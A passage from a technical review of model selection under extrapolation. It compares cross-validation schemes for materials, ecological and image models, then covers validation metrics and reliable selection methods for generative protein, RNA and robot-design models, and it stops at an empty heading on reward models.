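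The median over $k$ can hide the failure that the method is meant to reveal. Meredig and colleagues also generated 1,000 points in three groups. When the groups were tight, the scores dropped steeply once $k$ matched the true number of groups. With more clusters, k-means presumably splits the natural groups, so withheld points again have close neighbours in the training set. The random forest's median correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.99 for random folds, but its standard deviation across $k$ was 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1.

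Another problem is that clusters of materials can differ in size by orders of magnitude, as *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) notes. If one of ten clusters contains 90% of the data, withholding that cluster mainly tests how well a model learns from the remaining 10%. A cluster may also lie between the others, in which case predicting it is interpolation.

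### Ordering the data by output

A materials scientist usually wants a property value higher than any on record, and the data don't come in clusters. In *Evaluating explorative prediction power of machine learning algorithms for materials discovery*, Xiong, Cui and colleagues (2020) therefore sort the materials by the property being predicted and divide them into $k$ equal groups. They fit the model to the first group and predict the second, then fit it to the first two and predict the third, and so on. In a stricter version, they skip one or more groups between the training data and the test group.

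They tested five models with 100 groups. The models also used different descriptions of each material. The table gives mean absolute errors, first for random folds and then for forward validation.

| Model | Formation energy (eV per atom) | Band gap (eV) | Superconducting temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.218 → 0.248 | 0.755 → 0.769 | 6.1 → 7.8 |
| Random forest | 0.093 → 0.192 | 0.451 → 0.697 | 5.3 → 8.9 |
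| Fully connected network | 0.079 → 0.113 | 0.516 → 0.627 | 8.7 → 10.6 |
| Convolutional network | 0.109 → 0.161 | 0.543 → 0.651 | 30.0 → 30.9 |
| Crystal graph network | 0.124 → 0.112 | 0.537 → 0.697 | Not tested |

The rank correlation between the two sets of errors, calculated here from their unrounded figures, is 0.3 for formation energy, 0.3 for band gap and 0.8 for superconductors. On formation energy, the fully connected network has the lowest random-fold error, and its forward error is within 1% of the best. On band gap, the random forest has the lowest random-fold error but ranks fourth on forward error, 11% above the best. The random forest also has the lowest random-fold error on superconductors. There the nearest-neighbour rule beats it on forward error, as it did with withheld clusters, although the random forest still has the lowest forward root-mean-square error.

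The forward error depends heavily on the number of groups. For the random forest on formation energy, it was 0.350 with 10 groups, 0.192 with 100 and 0.179 with 500, while the error from random folds stayed between 0.092 and 0.095. Some of the increase over random folds comes from smaller training sets rather than extrapolation, because forward validation trains on only about half the data on average, and on just one group at the start.

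Forward validation also rewards models for predicting high values. Every withheld material has a value at least as high as the whole training set, so the test never penalises a model for overrating an ordinary material. Real lists of candidates consist mostly of ordinary materials. Xiong and colleagues' "exploration accuracy", the share of withheld materials for which a model predicts at least the training maximum, has the same weakness, because a model that predicted an absurdly high value for everything would score 100%. A score of zero is more informative. The random forest and the nearest-neighbour rule scored zero on all three properties, since neither can predict a value above its training data. (Researchers who compare generative models of designs use a similar hold-out of high-scoring designs.)

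### Leaving out blocks

Ecologists faced the problem of close relatives earlier, because neighbouring sites have similar soil and weather and related species have similar bodies. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) recommend withholding blocks of related data. The modeller first measures how far apart two observations must be to stop resembling each other, then decides whether the model must predict for new places, groups or conditions. The blocks should be at least as large as the measured distance and should divide the data by whatever will be new when the model is used. If a model must predict the movements of new animals, for example, each block is one animal.

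One of their simulations tests selection directly, because they knew the true function. They generated body masses for 50 simulated species from a quadratic function of latitude and gave related species similar deviations from the curve. They then used several criteria to choose among eight polynomials of increasing complexity, and repeated this 100 times. With random folds, ordinary LOO or a standard criterion that ignores relatedness, they chose the correct form in only 12% to 18% of the simulations, compared with 12.5% expected from random guessing.

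These criteria usually chose a polynomial that was too complex. A withheld species tended to have a close relative in the training set that deviated from the curve in the same direction, so a polynomial that bent towards the relative also came closer to the withheld species. Blocked folds did well because they removed the relatives. LOO also did well when Roberts and colleagues left out every species within a certain evolutionary distance of the withheld one. The best method, which was correct 60% of the time, explicitly fitted the correlations between relatives, but it had an advantage because its assumptions matched the simulation.

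This is good evidence that blocking can improve a ranking when errors are correlated between neighbours. It is less clear how much the wrong choices would have reduced predictive accuracy, since an overly complex polynomial may still predict well at familiar latitudes. A deterministic simulator has no random deviations shared between relatives, but a similar problem arises when many runs come from a few closely related designs.

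Roberts and colleagues also tested how well cross-validation estimates error, using random forests to predict the abundance of a species on 100 simulated landscapes. They measured each model's true error on the other 99 landscapes. Random folds gave estimates that were much too low, and blocks came much closer if they were substantially larger than the distance over which the errors were correlated.

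On real data, blocking always seems to raise the error but often leaves the models in the same order. In *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), which covers models of fine-particle air pollution, withholding spatial blocks raised every model's error (one RMSE rose from 0.41 to 0.53) but did not change the conclusions about how the models compare. In *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025), boosted trees consistently beat random forests under several kinds of folds, although the paper cautions that different folds may favour different models.

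*Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) provides a counterexample. It compares an ordinary regression with three spatial models, which borrow information from neighbouring areas. The spatial model with the best AIC (a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters) had the largest error of the three spatial models when whole regions were withheld. Each spatial model's RMSE was about one percentage point higher with withheld regions than with random folds, while the ordinary regression's RMSE hardly rose.

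### The dispute over map accuracy

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that spatial folds, which withhold whole regions, hide the advantage of borrowing from neighbours when a map has data points everywhere. They define a map's accuracy as its average error over every location, most of which may be close to a data point. Spatial folds test only predictions far from any data, so they can greatly overestimate this error.

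They tested this on an existing map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 locations, fitted a random forest with 28 predictors such as climate and soil, and estimated its error in several ways. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling methods. Random folds gave nearly the right error on average when the locations were evenly or randomly spread, but underestimated it when the locations were clustered. Spatial folds overestimated the error, and leave-one-out with a 350-kilometre exclusion zone around each withheld point severely overestimated it in every case.

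Wadoux and colleagues conclude that the only sound method is to check the map at new, randomly chosen locations. In their experiment, this gave unbiased estimates however the original data were sampled. It corresponds to running the simulator at inputs drawn from the deployment distribution. Both are often impossible because new data are too expensive or cannot be obtained.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, argue that folds should match the intended use. Most maps fall between pure interpolation and pure extrapolation, they argue, so neither random nor spatial folds suit them all. The choice can greatly change the reported accuracy. They cite a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which $R^2$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the evaluation method, and a global map of soil worms whose $R^2$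 was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Roberts and colleagues had already written that random folds may give fair error estimates when a model will predict only within the ranges it was trained on, and that blocks can force unnecessary extrapolation. Wadoux and colleagues found, like their opponents, that random folds give overly optimistic estimates for clustered data. The dispute is almost entirely about how to estimate a model's error. Both Amazon experiments used a single type of model, so neither shows which folds are best for choosing among several.

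### Matching the distances

Linnenbrink and colleagues favour folds that imitate how far the model will have to reach. The method they tested works as follows:

1. For each location where the model will predict, find the distance to the nearest training point.
2. Divide the training points into folds, and for each withheld point find the distance to the nearest point in the other folds.
3. Look for the division that makes the two sets of distances most alike.

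The Wasserstein distance measures the mismatch between the two sets of distances. For two equally long lists, it is the average absolute difference between corresponding entries after sorting both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four prediction locations are 1, 2, 3 and 6 kilometres from the nearest data. Random folds whose held-out points are 1, 1, 1 and 1 kilometres from the nearest training data have a mismatch of 2 kilometres. Spatial blocks with distances of 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mismatch of 3.5, and folds with distances of 1, 2, 3 and 5 have a mismatch of 0.25, so the last set is the best choice. Modellers can also measure distances between predictor values instead of places, which suits simulators because their inputs have no geographic location.

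In their repetition of the Amazon experiment, matched folds gave reliable error estimates for random, uneven and clustered samples, but not when the whole prediction area was outside the sampled region. In that case, every fold-based method underestimated the error, including spatial blocks, which Wadoux and colleagues had found too pessimistic. The gaps between folds were still too small to imitate the gap between the samples and the prediction area, and conditions in the new region could differ in ways that distance does not capture.

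For such cases, Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend reporting the error only for the "area of applicability", where the predictors are no more unlike the training data than they were during cross-validation. This restriction brought the estimates closer to the true error. Like weighted conformal prediction, it avoids misleading estimates by giving none for the rest of the map, so it cannot help an engineer choose a surrogate for use there.

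### Materials benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Materials researchers now have tools and benchmarks for withholding data in many ways. *MatFold* (2025) automates a series of increasingly strict chemical and structural splits. Its tests showed some common patterns but also large differences between cases, so a result from one split may not apply to another.

The largest recent comparison is MatUQ, which Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*. They tested 12 graph neural networks, which treat a crystal as atoms joined by links, on 1,375 tasks built from six datasets. Some tasks withheld clusters of materials, and others withheld materials from sparsely populated parts of the data. The average error depended strongly on the split, ranging from 0.22 to 1.57 for the refractive index.

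No network was best for every property. On the hardest split for each dataset, CrystalFramer had the lowest error for two properties, ALIGNN for three and SODNet for one. A network that did well on one dataset could also do badly on another. SchNet ranked second for three properties, but its average error for superconducting temperatures was 69.5 million, compared with 61 for the best network.

These results don't show whether random folds would have picked the wrong networks, because Tan and colleagues don't rank the networks under random folds. The best network changed between properties, but it might have changed in the same way under random folds. For most of the datasets, Tan and colleagues also chose the number of clusters in their new split to make the errors as large as possible. The test is therefore demanding, but nobody knows whether the held-out materials resemble the next material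 a chemist will try.

*A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that comes closer to a real search. Models are trained on known crystals and then used to find stable ones among about 257,000 others, which earlier researchers had created largely by swapping chemically similar elements. A crystal counts as stable if no competing combination of materials has lower energy, so the decision depends on whether its energy is above or below a threshold.

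Riebesell and colleagues found that models with a low average error can still produce many false positives, because many crystals are close to the stability threshold. A model that predicts energies 0.03 eV per atom too low will accept every crystal that is actually 0.02 eV per atom above the threshold. A model with twice that error in the opposite direction will reject all of those crystals, though it will also reject some stable ones. Ranking models by average error can therefore lead a laboratory to pursue more unstable candidates even when the hold-out set is realistic, so the measure of success needs to be realistic too.

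### What image classification found

Researchers in image classification can collect new test data cheaply, so they have compared model rankings on a much larger scale. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested hundreds of classifiers on images like those they were trained on and on shifted ones, such as newly collected photographs of the same kinds of objects. On many of these shifts, almost every model lost accuracy, but its shifted accuracy was close to a linear function of its original accuracy (after a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%). Ordinary test accuracy therefore ranked the models well, even though it overestimated their accuracy on shifted images.

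There were exceptions even then, including some artificial image corruptions and tumour detection in tissue slides from a new hospital. A strong correlation across models of very different quality also doesn't show how the best few rank, which is usually what a developer needs to know.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that higher accuracy on ordinary held-out data can also go with lower accuracy on data from a different distribution. As an invented example, suppose that tissue shape identifies tumours correctly 80% of the time in any hospital, while stain colour does so 90% of the time in the training hospitals and 50% of the time elsewhere. The more a model relies on colour, the better it scores on random held-out slides and the worse it does in a new hospital. Teney, Lin and colleagues argue that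 earlier studies could miss such cases because they had mostly tested models already selected for high ordinary accuracy.

Withholding a hospital would expose the reliance on colour in that example. But withholding groups showed no general advantage in the best-known test of selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) trained classifiers on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested them on another, such as sketches. They chose each method's settings by accuracy either on random held-out images from the training domains or on each training domain withheld in turn. The random images led to better choices on several datasets and for several methods.

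The final test domain provides the independent check that most of the materials studies lack, so this is important evidence against assuming that a harder hold-out must lead to better choices. Leaving out a domain also leaves fewer domains to fit, and the best settings for three domains may not be the best for four. Neither rule was ideal, since choosing the settings on the test domain itself, which no developer could do in practice, raised the accuracy of ordinary training by about two more points. With careful tuning, ordinary training also did about as well as methods designed for new domains, so some earlier rankings of those methods may have reflected how researchers chose the settings.

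### The assumption behind the split

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that withholding one domain at a time makes sense if the training domains and the new one all come from the same population of domains. That may hold for hospitals, but it is much less plausible for an engineer whose target lies beyond all the design points in one direction, because most of the regions the engineer could withhold are in the middle of the design or on another side.

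Roberts and colleagues note that, as a result, the more closely one fold imitates the intended extrapolation, the less closely the others do. They suggest that the score on the most relevant fold may be more useful than the average over all folds. For the booster, withholding the fastest runs, unlike withholding the slowest, imitates a move to higher speed.

*A Bayesian Framework for Extrapolative Emulation of Spatially Gridded Simulation Data* (2026) applies this to a simulator that needs too much computation at fine resolution. Its "hold-next-out" method typically withholds only the finest available run and fits the surrogate to the coarser ones. It uses the withheld run to choose how strongly to smooth the surrogate, then refits the surrogate to all the runs before predicting at a still finer resolution. The method assumes the smoothing that worked for the last refinement will work for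 the next. That is reasonable if the output changes steadily as the resolution improves, but not if a new physical effect appears at the finer scale.

Some evidence suggests that choices made on imitated extrapolation can carry over to new materials. *MOTIF* (2026) uses a language model to propose ways of grouping materials and keeps only the groupings that reduce error on shifts constructed within the training data. On new families of layered perovskites, this lowered the average error in predicted band gap from 0.122 to 0.111 eV. The baseline was a model without such groupings, so the comparison doesn't show whether selecting groupings with random folds would have worked equally well.

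Engineers can also widen the gap and measure how the errors grow. Roberts and colleagues suggest repeating the validation with larger and larger blocks to find where predictions stop being useful. In the five-run example, the quadratic's error one step beyond the three training runs is 0.61 and the nearest-run surrogate's is 1.45. Two steps beyond, they are 2.20 and 2.33. If the quadratic's lead kept shrinking at that rate, the nearest-run surrogate would soon be ahead, as it is at $x=8$. But the same errors would have appeared if the true curve had turned down after $x=4$, and the quadratic would then have been the right choice.

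## Design tasks: choosing generative proposal models

Held-out error has no direct equivalent for a proposal model, which takes a score as input and returns a design. If the target is a protein that binds twice as strongly as any on record, the model may return a sequence that nobody has made, and its true score is unknown until a laboratory makes and measures the protein.

Withholding known proteins is not enough to evaluate a generative model's designs. If a withheld protein has a score of 50 and the model, asked for a score of 50, returns a different protein, that isn't an error, since many proteins may have that score. Whether the answer is good depends on the new protein's true score. Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, liken the model's designs to a synthetic test set without labels. The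 designs should also come from a different distribution than the training data, because the aim is a higher score than any in the data.

Developers still have to choose among proposal models with different architectures and settings, so they use substitutes for test error that they can calculate from existing data.

### Five substitutes for test error

Held-out likelihood measures the probability that a model assigns to real high-scoring designs that were not in its training data. It is a natural choice because many generative models are trained by maximising likelihood, but a model can score well on it and still produce many bad designs. Suppose model A produces only good designs, while model B samples from A half the time and produces junk the other half. B gives each good design at least half the probability that A does, so its average log-likelihood is lower by at most $\ln 2$, or about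 0.69. This is a small penalty for wasting half the designs, and the limit is the same however bad the junk is.

Beckham and colleagues used diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a design remains. For these models, the likelihood of a design given a requested score is too hard to calculate, so the researchers used the denoising loss. To compute this loss, the developer adds known noise to a held-out design, has the model predict the noise, and averages the squared error.

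The other substitutes need a validation oracle, a model fitted to labelled data that stands in for the true objective. One is the mean predicted reward, where "reward" is the field's term for a design's score. The developer uses the proposal model to generate designs intended to score highly, then averages the oracle's predictions for them. This is the most direct measure, but it is subject to the optimizer's curse. The oracle overestimates some designs, and a proposal model that happens to produce many of them gets a high average.

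Agreement compares each requested score $y_i$ with the oracle's prediction $\hat f(\tilde x_i)$ for the design $\tilde x_i$ that the model returns:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(y_i-\hat f(\tilde x_i)\bigr)^2.$$

Lower values are better. In the following invented example, three proposal models are each asked for designs with a score of 80. For simplicity, the oracle gives the same prediction for all of a model's designs.

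| Model | Predicted score | Agreement | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 3,600 | 30 |
| B | 79 | 1 | 70 |
| C | 95 | 225 | 90 |

Ranking by mean predicted reward puts A first, although its designs are the worst. Ranking by agreement correctly puts A last, but it puts B ahead of C because C's designs are better than the developer requested.

Fréchet distance measures how closely the generated designs, as a group, resemble real high-scoring ones. The developer passes both sets through the oracle, records the values in one of its hidden layers, and fits a normal distribution to each set of values. With a single hidden value, the squared distance is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of distribution $i$. A model that reproduced the known good designs would score perfectly, but one that went well beyond them could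 score badly.

The fifth metric is the sum of density and coverage. Density measures the extent to which generated designs lie near real ones, and coverage is the share of real designs that have a generated design nearby.

### A direct test on four tasks

As far as Beckham and colleagues knew, nobody had rigorously compared such metrics for design tasks. Their method was to use tasks with a cheap true objective, find out which metric tracks it best, and then recommend that metric for tasks where the truth is expensive:

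1. Split the labelled designs at a threshold score. The low-scoring ones form the training set, and the higher-scoring ones form the validation set.
2. Fit the validation oracle to both sets.
3. Train diffusion models with many different settings on the low-scoring designs only.
4. Ask each model for scores taken from the validation set, which are higher than any in its training data, and calculate the five metrics.
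5. Use the oracle to pick the 128 most promising designs from each model, find their average true score, and correlate this with each metric across the settings.

The oracle has an advantage over the models it evaluates, because its training data include high-scoring designs. The four tasks were:

| Task | Numbers per design | Training designs | All designs | Source of true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
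| Body of an ant-like robot (Ant) | 60 | 10,004 | 25,009 | Simulator |
| Body of a four-legged robot (D'Kitty) | 56 | 10,004 | 25,009 | Simulator |
| Superconducting material | 86 | 17,014 | 21,263 | Random forest |
| Controller for a hopping robot (Hopper) | 5,126 | 1,600 | 3,200 | Simulator |

No simulator was available for the superconductors, so a random forest fitted to all the data approximated the true objective. A random forest cannot predict above its highest training value, so this task cannot show whether a model has found a material better than any in the data. The validation oracle also shares training data with the forest, so it may make some of the same mistakes.

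Beckham and colleagues tested two ways of steering the models towards a requested score, one on all four tasks and the other on three of them. Agreement correlated most strongly with the true score in three of these seven comparisons, Fréchet distance in two, mean predicted reward and denoising loss in one each, and density and coverage in none.

Agreement's lead is weak evidence that it is the best metric. If all five metrics were equally good and the comparisons independent, some metric would win at least three of the seven about two thirds of the time. Counting wins also understates how well mean predicted reward did, since it was one of the top two metrics on three of the four tasks with the first kind of steering.

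Denoising loss was the best of the five metrics on Hopper, where each design is a complete set of weights for the neural network that controls the robot. It is the only one of the five that doesn't use the validation oracle, which may have been too inaccurate to be useful with only 3,200 examples and 5,126 numbers per design. Even so, the best design from the selected model was worse than the best training design, scoring 0.143 on average compared with 0.272, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores in the full dataset. On Ant, the selected model made a large improvement, scoring 0.954 compared with 0.565 for the best training design.

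The correlations also depend on which settings Beckham and colleagues varied. One setting, the guidance strength, controls how strongly the requested score steers the model. Too much guidance reduces the variety of the designs, and designs that should score highly can turn out to be poor, while too little causes the model to miss high-scoring designs. This setting had a very large effect on the true scores, so a metric could correlate strongly with them by separating good guidance strengths from bad ones. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that a metric can choose among several well-tuned models, which is harder.

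In *reflecting on past work* (2025), Beckham also acknowledges that the study chose the best metric for each task by its correlation with the true scores, then reported results for the models that metric selected on the same task. Beckham concedes that this biases the results towards optimism, and that ideally the study would have shown that the metrics work on other tasks. A developer with a new task has no true scores for deciding whether to use agreement or Fréchet distance.

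Beckham also recommends retraining the selected model on all the labelled data before sending designs to a laboratory. This makes better use of the data, but it assumes that settings which worked for extrapolating from low to high known scores will also work for extrapolating from high known scores to unknown ones. Validation on a withheld region of inputs relies on the same kind of assumption.

### When the lowest error leads to the worst designs

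A surrogate that guides a search has an ordinary held-out error, which an engineer can measure on high-scoring designs to imitate the search. On the two design tasks described earlier, Tan and colleagues found that this error predicted the quality of the final design poorly and that their ranking measure predicted it better. The table gives the rank correlations for all five of their tasks. A positive value means that surrogates with better results on the held-out designs led to better final designs.

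| Task | Squared error | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| D'Kitty | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| DNA binding, 8 letters | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| DNA binding, 10 letters | −0.57 | −0.09 |

(The figure of 0.64 quoted earlier for the ranking measure on D'Kitty comes from a separate plot in the same paper.)

On the ten-letter DNA task, surrogates with lower squared error tended to lead to worse designs, so choosing a surrogate by its error would usually have been worse than choosing at random. The held-out designs were high-scoring, so using validation data that resembled the target was not enough to prevent this. The ranking measure did better than squared error on every task, but no better than chance on this one. Each correlation was computed from 40 fits of only five methods, so the exact values are uncertain.

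The correlations may be weak partly because the result depends on the search as well as the surrogate. Tan and colleagues report scores for two methods of searching ordinary regression surrogates. Gradient ascent follows the surrogate's slope uphill, while CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that repeatedly samples new designs around the best ones so far. Scores are again scaled so that 0 is the lowest score in the full dataset and 1 is the highest.

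| Task | Best training design | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.273 | 1.712 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.725 |

CMA-ES did far better than gradient ascent on Ant, though its results varied greatly between runs, and gradient ascent did better on D'Kitty. A surrogate's held-out error is the same whichever search the engineer uses, so it cannot predict this difference. On D'Kitty, both searches ended with designs worse than the best one in the training data.

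Tan and colleagues then trained surrogates to order designs correctly instead of predicting their scores. The better of their two main versions had an average rank of 2.2 among 22 methods over the five tasks, compared with 5.9 for the best earlier method. These surrogates had high squared error on held-out high-scoring designs, so an engineer selecting by that error would probably have rejected them. When Tan and colleagues replaced squared error with a ranking loss in nine existing methods, the score fell in only two of the 45 combinations of method and task, although many of the gains were small.

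### When the best designs are far from the data

Training a surrogate to rank designs correctly cannot remove the need to extrapolate. Lyu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that a surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a worse one. The bound includes the ranking error on the training data, a term for the surrogate's flexibility, and the average distance from the near-optimal designs to the nearest data. The distance term remains even if the surrogate fits the training data perfectly and the engineer collects more data in the same region.

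They conclude that in some cases no method limited to existing data can avoid overestimating designs. Their bound doesn't establish this on its own, because an upper bound that grows with distance shows only that the guarantee gets weaker. The surrogate may still rank distant designs correctly. The earlier example of three curves that fit the same runs and then diverge is a stronger argument.

Lyu and colleagues also measured ranking errors on the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs and three equally good optima. They trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs. The surrogate trained on squared error produced a flattened landscape and missed one of the high-scoring regions. Ranking errors rose for all three types of surrogate as designs further from the data were included, but the same type had the fewest errors at every distance and also led to the best final designs.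 An engineer could therefore have identified the best surrogate by comparing errors close to the data, although its error there would have underestimated its error further away. This is only one simple function, and the calculation used true values that an engineer wouldn't have.

Proposal models can have the opposite problem and stay too close to the data. In *The Offline-Frontier Shift*, Holly, Zavoianu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with several objectives, such as making a part both strong and light. The best designs form the Pareto front, which contains the designs that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Generative methods do well on hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible outcomes the proposed designs match or beat. But the study found that these methods consistently did worse than evolutionary searches on other metrics, such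 as generational distance, the average distance from the proposed designs to the front.

The two metrics can easily rank methods differently. Suppose there are two objectives, both to be maximised, and each design on the front has scores that add up to 10. One method proposes two designs, one scoring 5 on both objectives and the other scoring 0.5 and 5.5. A second method proposes a single design that scores 4.5 on both.

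| Method | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Generational distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Two designs | 25.25 | 1.41 |
| One design | 20.25 | 0.71 |

The method that proposed two designs has the better hypervolume because one of them is on the Pareto front. Its second design is poor, so the other method has the better generational distance. Hypervolume matters more to an engineer who can test every design before building one.

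Holly and colleagues attribute the weakness of generative methods to the gap between the dataset and the front. They observed that the generated designs had outcomes close to those in the data, and they argue that the models need to sample outcomes outside that distribution. Fréchet distance would probably not reveal this weakness, because it is lowest when a model's designs resemble known ones.

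### Selecting by a success criterion

Many laboratories need a proposal model whose designs are good enough to justify the cost of making them, even if it isn't the best model. *Forecasting labels under distribution-shift for machine-guided sequence design* (Wheelock, Malina and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that predicts the distribution of true scores in a library of perhaps 100,000 protein variants before a laboratory makes it. In the paper's tests, this worked better than using the model's raw predictions.

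Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, turn the choice into a set of hypothesis tests. Their method starts with a menu of configurations, each specifying everything needed to produce designs, including the algorithm, its settings and any models it uses. The developer sets a success criterion, such as an average true score of at least $\tau$, or at least 10% of designs scoring above some value. The method returns the configurations with strong enough evidence of meeting the criterion, and it may return none.

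The evidence combines predictions for new designs with held-out labelled data. For the average true score, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y(\tilde x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)\bigl[y_j-\hat y(x_j)\bigr].$$

The first sum averages the predictions for $N$ designs from the configuration. The second averages the prediction errors on $n$ held-out designs, each multiplied by the density ratio $w$ between the configuration's designs and the labelled data. As with importance weighting for surrogates, the expected value of this weighted average is the mean prediction error on the new designs. Adding it to the average prediction therefore gives the right answer on average, even if the predictions are much too high.

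Suppose the average prediction is 1.4, the correction is −0.5, and the criterion is an average true score of at least 0.8. The estimate is then 0.9. If its standard error is 0.04, it is 2.5 standard errors above the threshold, which gives a p-value of 0.006.

Whether that is enough depends on the number of configurations being considered. The method divides 0.10 by this number to keep the total risk of a false selection at 10%, and the stricter limit for larger sets protects against the optimizer's curse. This configuration passes when there are ten, because the p-value must be at most 0.01, but fails when there are 101, because the limit drops to about 0.001.

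The guarantee in this example is a probability of at least 90% that all returned configurations meet the criterion. It requires known density ratios and held-out data drawn at random, independently of the data used to train the predictive models. A given design's true scores must also have the same distribution in the laboratory as in the labelled data. The strict version calculates the p-value more slowly than the normal approximation above, but the approximation also kept the error rate below the target in the tests with known ratios.

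If the method returns five configurations, all five should be good enough, but the guarantee does not cover their order. The developer can choose among them on other grounds, such as the variety of their designs. The method can also fail to select a successful configuration. As a configuration's designs move away from the labelled data, the effective sample size falls, and eventually the evidence is too weak to justify selecting it, however good the designs are.

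### Results for protein and RNA

In the protein test, the task was to choose the amino acids at four positions in GB1, which binds to antibodies. An earlier laboratory study had measured the binding of all 160,000 combinations, so Fannjiang and Park could look up the true score of every design. On their logarithmic scale, the natural protein scores 0, and the labelled data averaged −4.8.

Each of the 101 configurations drew the amino acids at the four positions independently, with probabilities tilted towards variants with high predictions. Laboratories make real protein libraries in much the same way. The configurations differed only in a temperature setting. Lower temperatures tilted the probabilities more strongly and produced designs further from the labelled data. Both the design density and the labelled density are products of four known probabilities, so the density ratios are exact.

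Fannjiang and Park trained the predictive model on 5,000 labelled variants and held out another 5,000. For comparison, they selected configurations by predictions alone, using a model trained on all 10,000. Selection by predictions had an error rate of 100% for most thresholds between 0 and 1.5, meaning that at least one selected configuration failed the criterion in every trial. A method that used the held-out data to calibrate uncertainty about individual designs also had a 100% error rate for most of those thresholds. The error rate of Fannjiang and Park's method stayed below the 10% target at every threshold. Their method always selected at least one configuration over a wide range of thresholds, but did so less often as the threshold rose above 1.

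They also tested Wheelock and colleagues' forecasts with three settings for how far a forecast could depart from the training data. Two of the settings never selected a configuration. The most permissive setting did well at thresholds below 0.5 but selected nothing at higher thresholds, even though some configurations could meet them. A method adapted from conformal prediction, with a guarantee similar to the new method's, never selected anything.

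This is strong evidence that held-out labels are more useful for correcting the predictions than as extra training data, but the conditions were favourable. The labelled variants were spread almost evenly over all 160,000 combinations, so overlap was nearly ideal. About 60 of the 10,000 labelled variants (0.6%) scored above 1, so the data already contained good designs. The configurations had to produce such designs much more often, which is easier than finding a protein better than any in the data.

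The RNA test was closer to ordinary practice. The task was to design 50-letter sequences that bind to a target. A folding program provided the true scores. The labelled sequences were random mutants of a single starting sequence, with an 8% chance of a change at each position. The menu's 78 configurations combined five design algorithms, various settings and three types of predictive model. The design densities had no formulas, so Fannjiang and Park estimated the ratios with a classifier trained to tell designs from labelled sequences.

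The 10% guarantee no longer applied, and the method's error rate exceeded 10% once the required average rose above 0.32 (the labelled data averaged 0.28). The configurations it wrongly selected usually fell only slightly short of the threshold. Selection by predictions alone again failed every time over much of the range. The most cautious version of the forecasts made few errors but selected nothing at thresholds of 0.37 and above, while the new method still found configurations at higher thresholds.

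The ratios were hard to estimate, probably because the way the mutants were made produced few that were far from the starting sequence. Mutants differ from it at four positions on average, and out of 5,000, only about two would differ at 12 or more. Overlap holds in theory because every possible sequence has some chance of appearing in the labelled data, but a configuration whose designs change a dozen positions would have almost no similar labelled sequences.

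*Is novelty predictable?* (2023) describes the same difficulty for proteins, where the large number of dimensions makes density ratios especially hard to estimate. Developers can usually generate as many designs as they like easily, which helps them estimate the design density but doesn't give them more labelled data.

Another way to make the estimates more stable is to compare designs by a few summary features. *ConfHit* (2026), which gives similar guarantees for generated molecules, estimates densities from four numbers taken from the last hidden layer of a property predictor. It uses five-fold cross-validation to choose the amount of smoothing that gives held-out molecules the highest likelihood. This helps fit the density where there are molecules, but it does not test the estimate in regions that only the new designs reach. Using only four features can also make overlap look better than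 it is. Two molecules can have nearly the same features but very different true scores, and the correction is then wrong even if the feature densities are exact.

A laboratory that can make new measurements may not need density ratios. With 5,000 measurements divided equally among 78 configurations, it could test 64 of each configuration's own designs, much as it would audit a surrogate's selections. The held-out method is more attractive when the labels already exist or when new ones would take months.

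### Laboratory evidence

Most of the evidence on choosing proposal models comes from simulators and existing datasets. *Beyond the training set* (2023), which uses a classifier to detect designs unlike the training data, notes that it is still unclear how well performance on simulated tasks predicts real-world performance.

In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Freschlin, Fahlberg and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of neural network on the same GB1 binding data, used each one to design new variants, and tested thousands of the designs in the laboratory. These networks were surrogates that guided a search, not proposal models, but the engineer's choice is similar. The simpler networks were best at designing strong binders fairly close to the training data. Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in the sequence, could still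 design proteins that folded much further from the data, but those proteins no longer bound. Combining several convolutional networks made the designs close to the data more reliable. The best choice therefore depended on how far the search went and whether the protein had to bind or only fold.

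## Reward models: held-out preference accuracy and the policy that results

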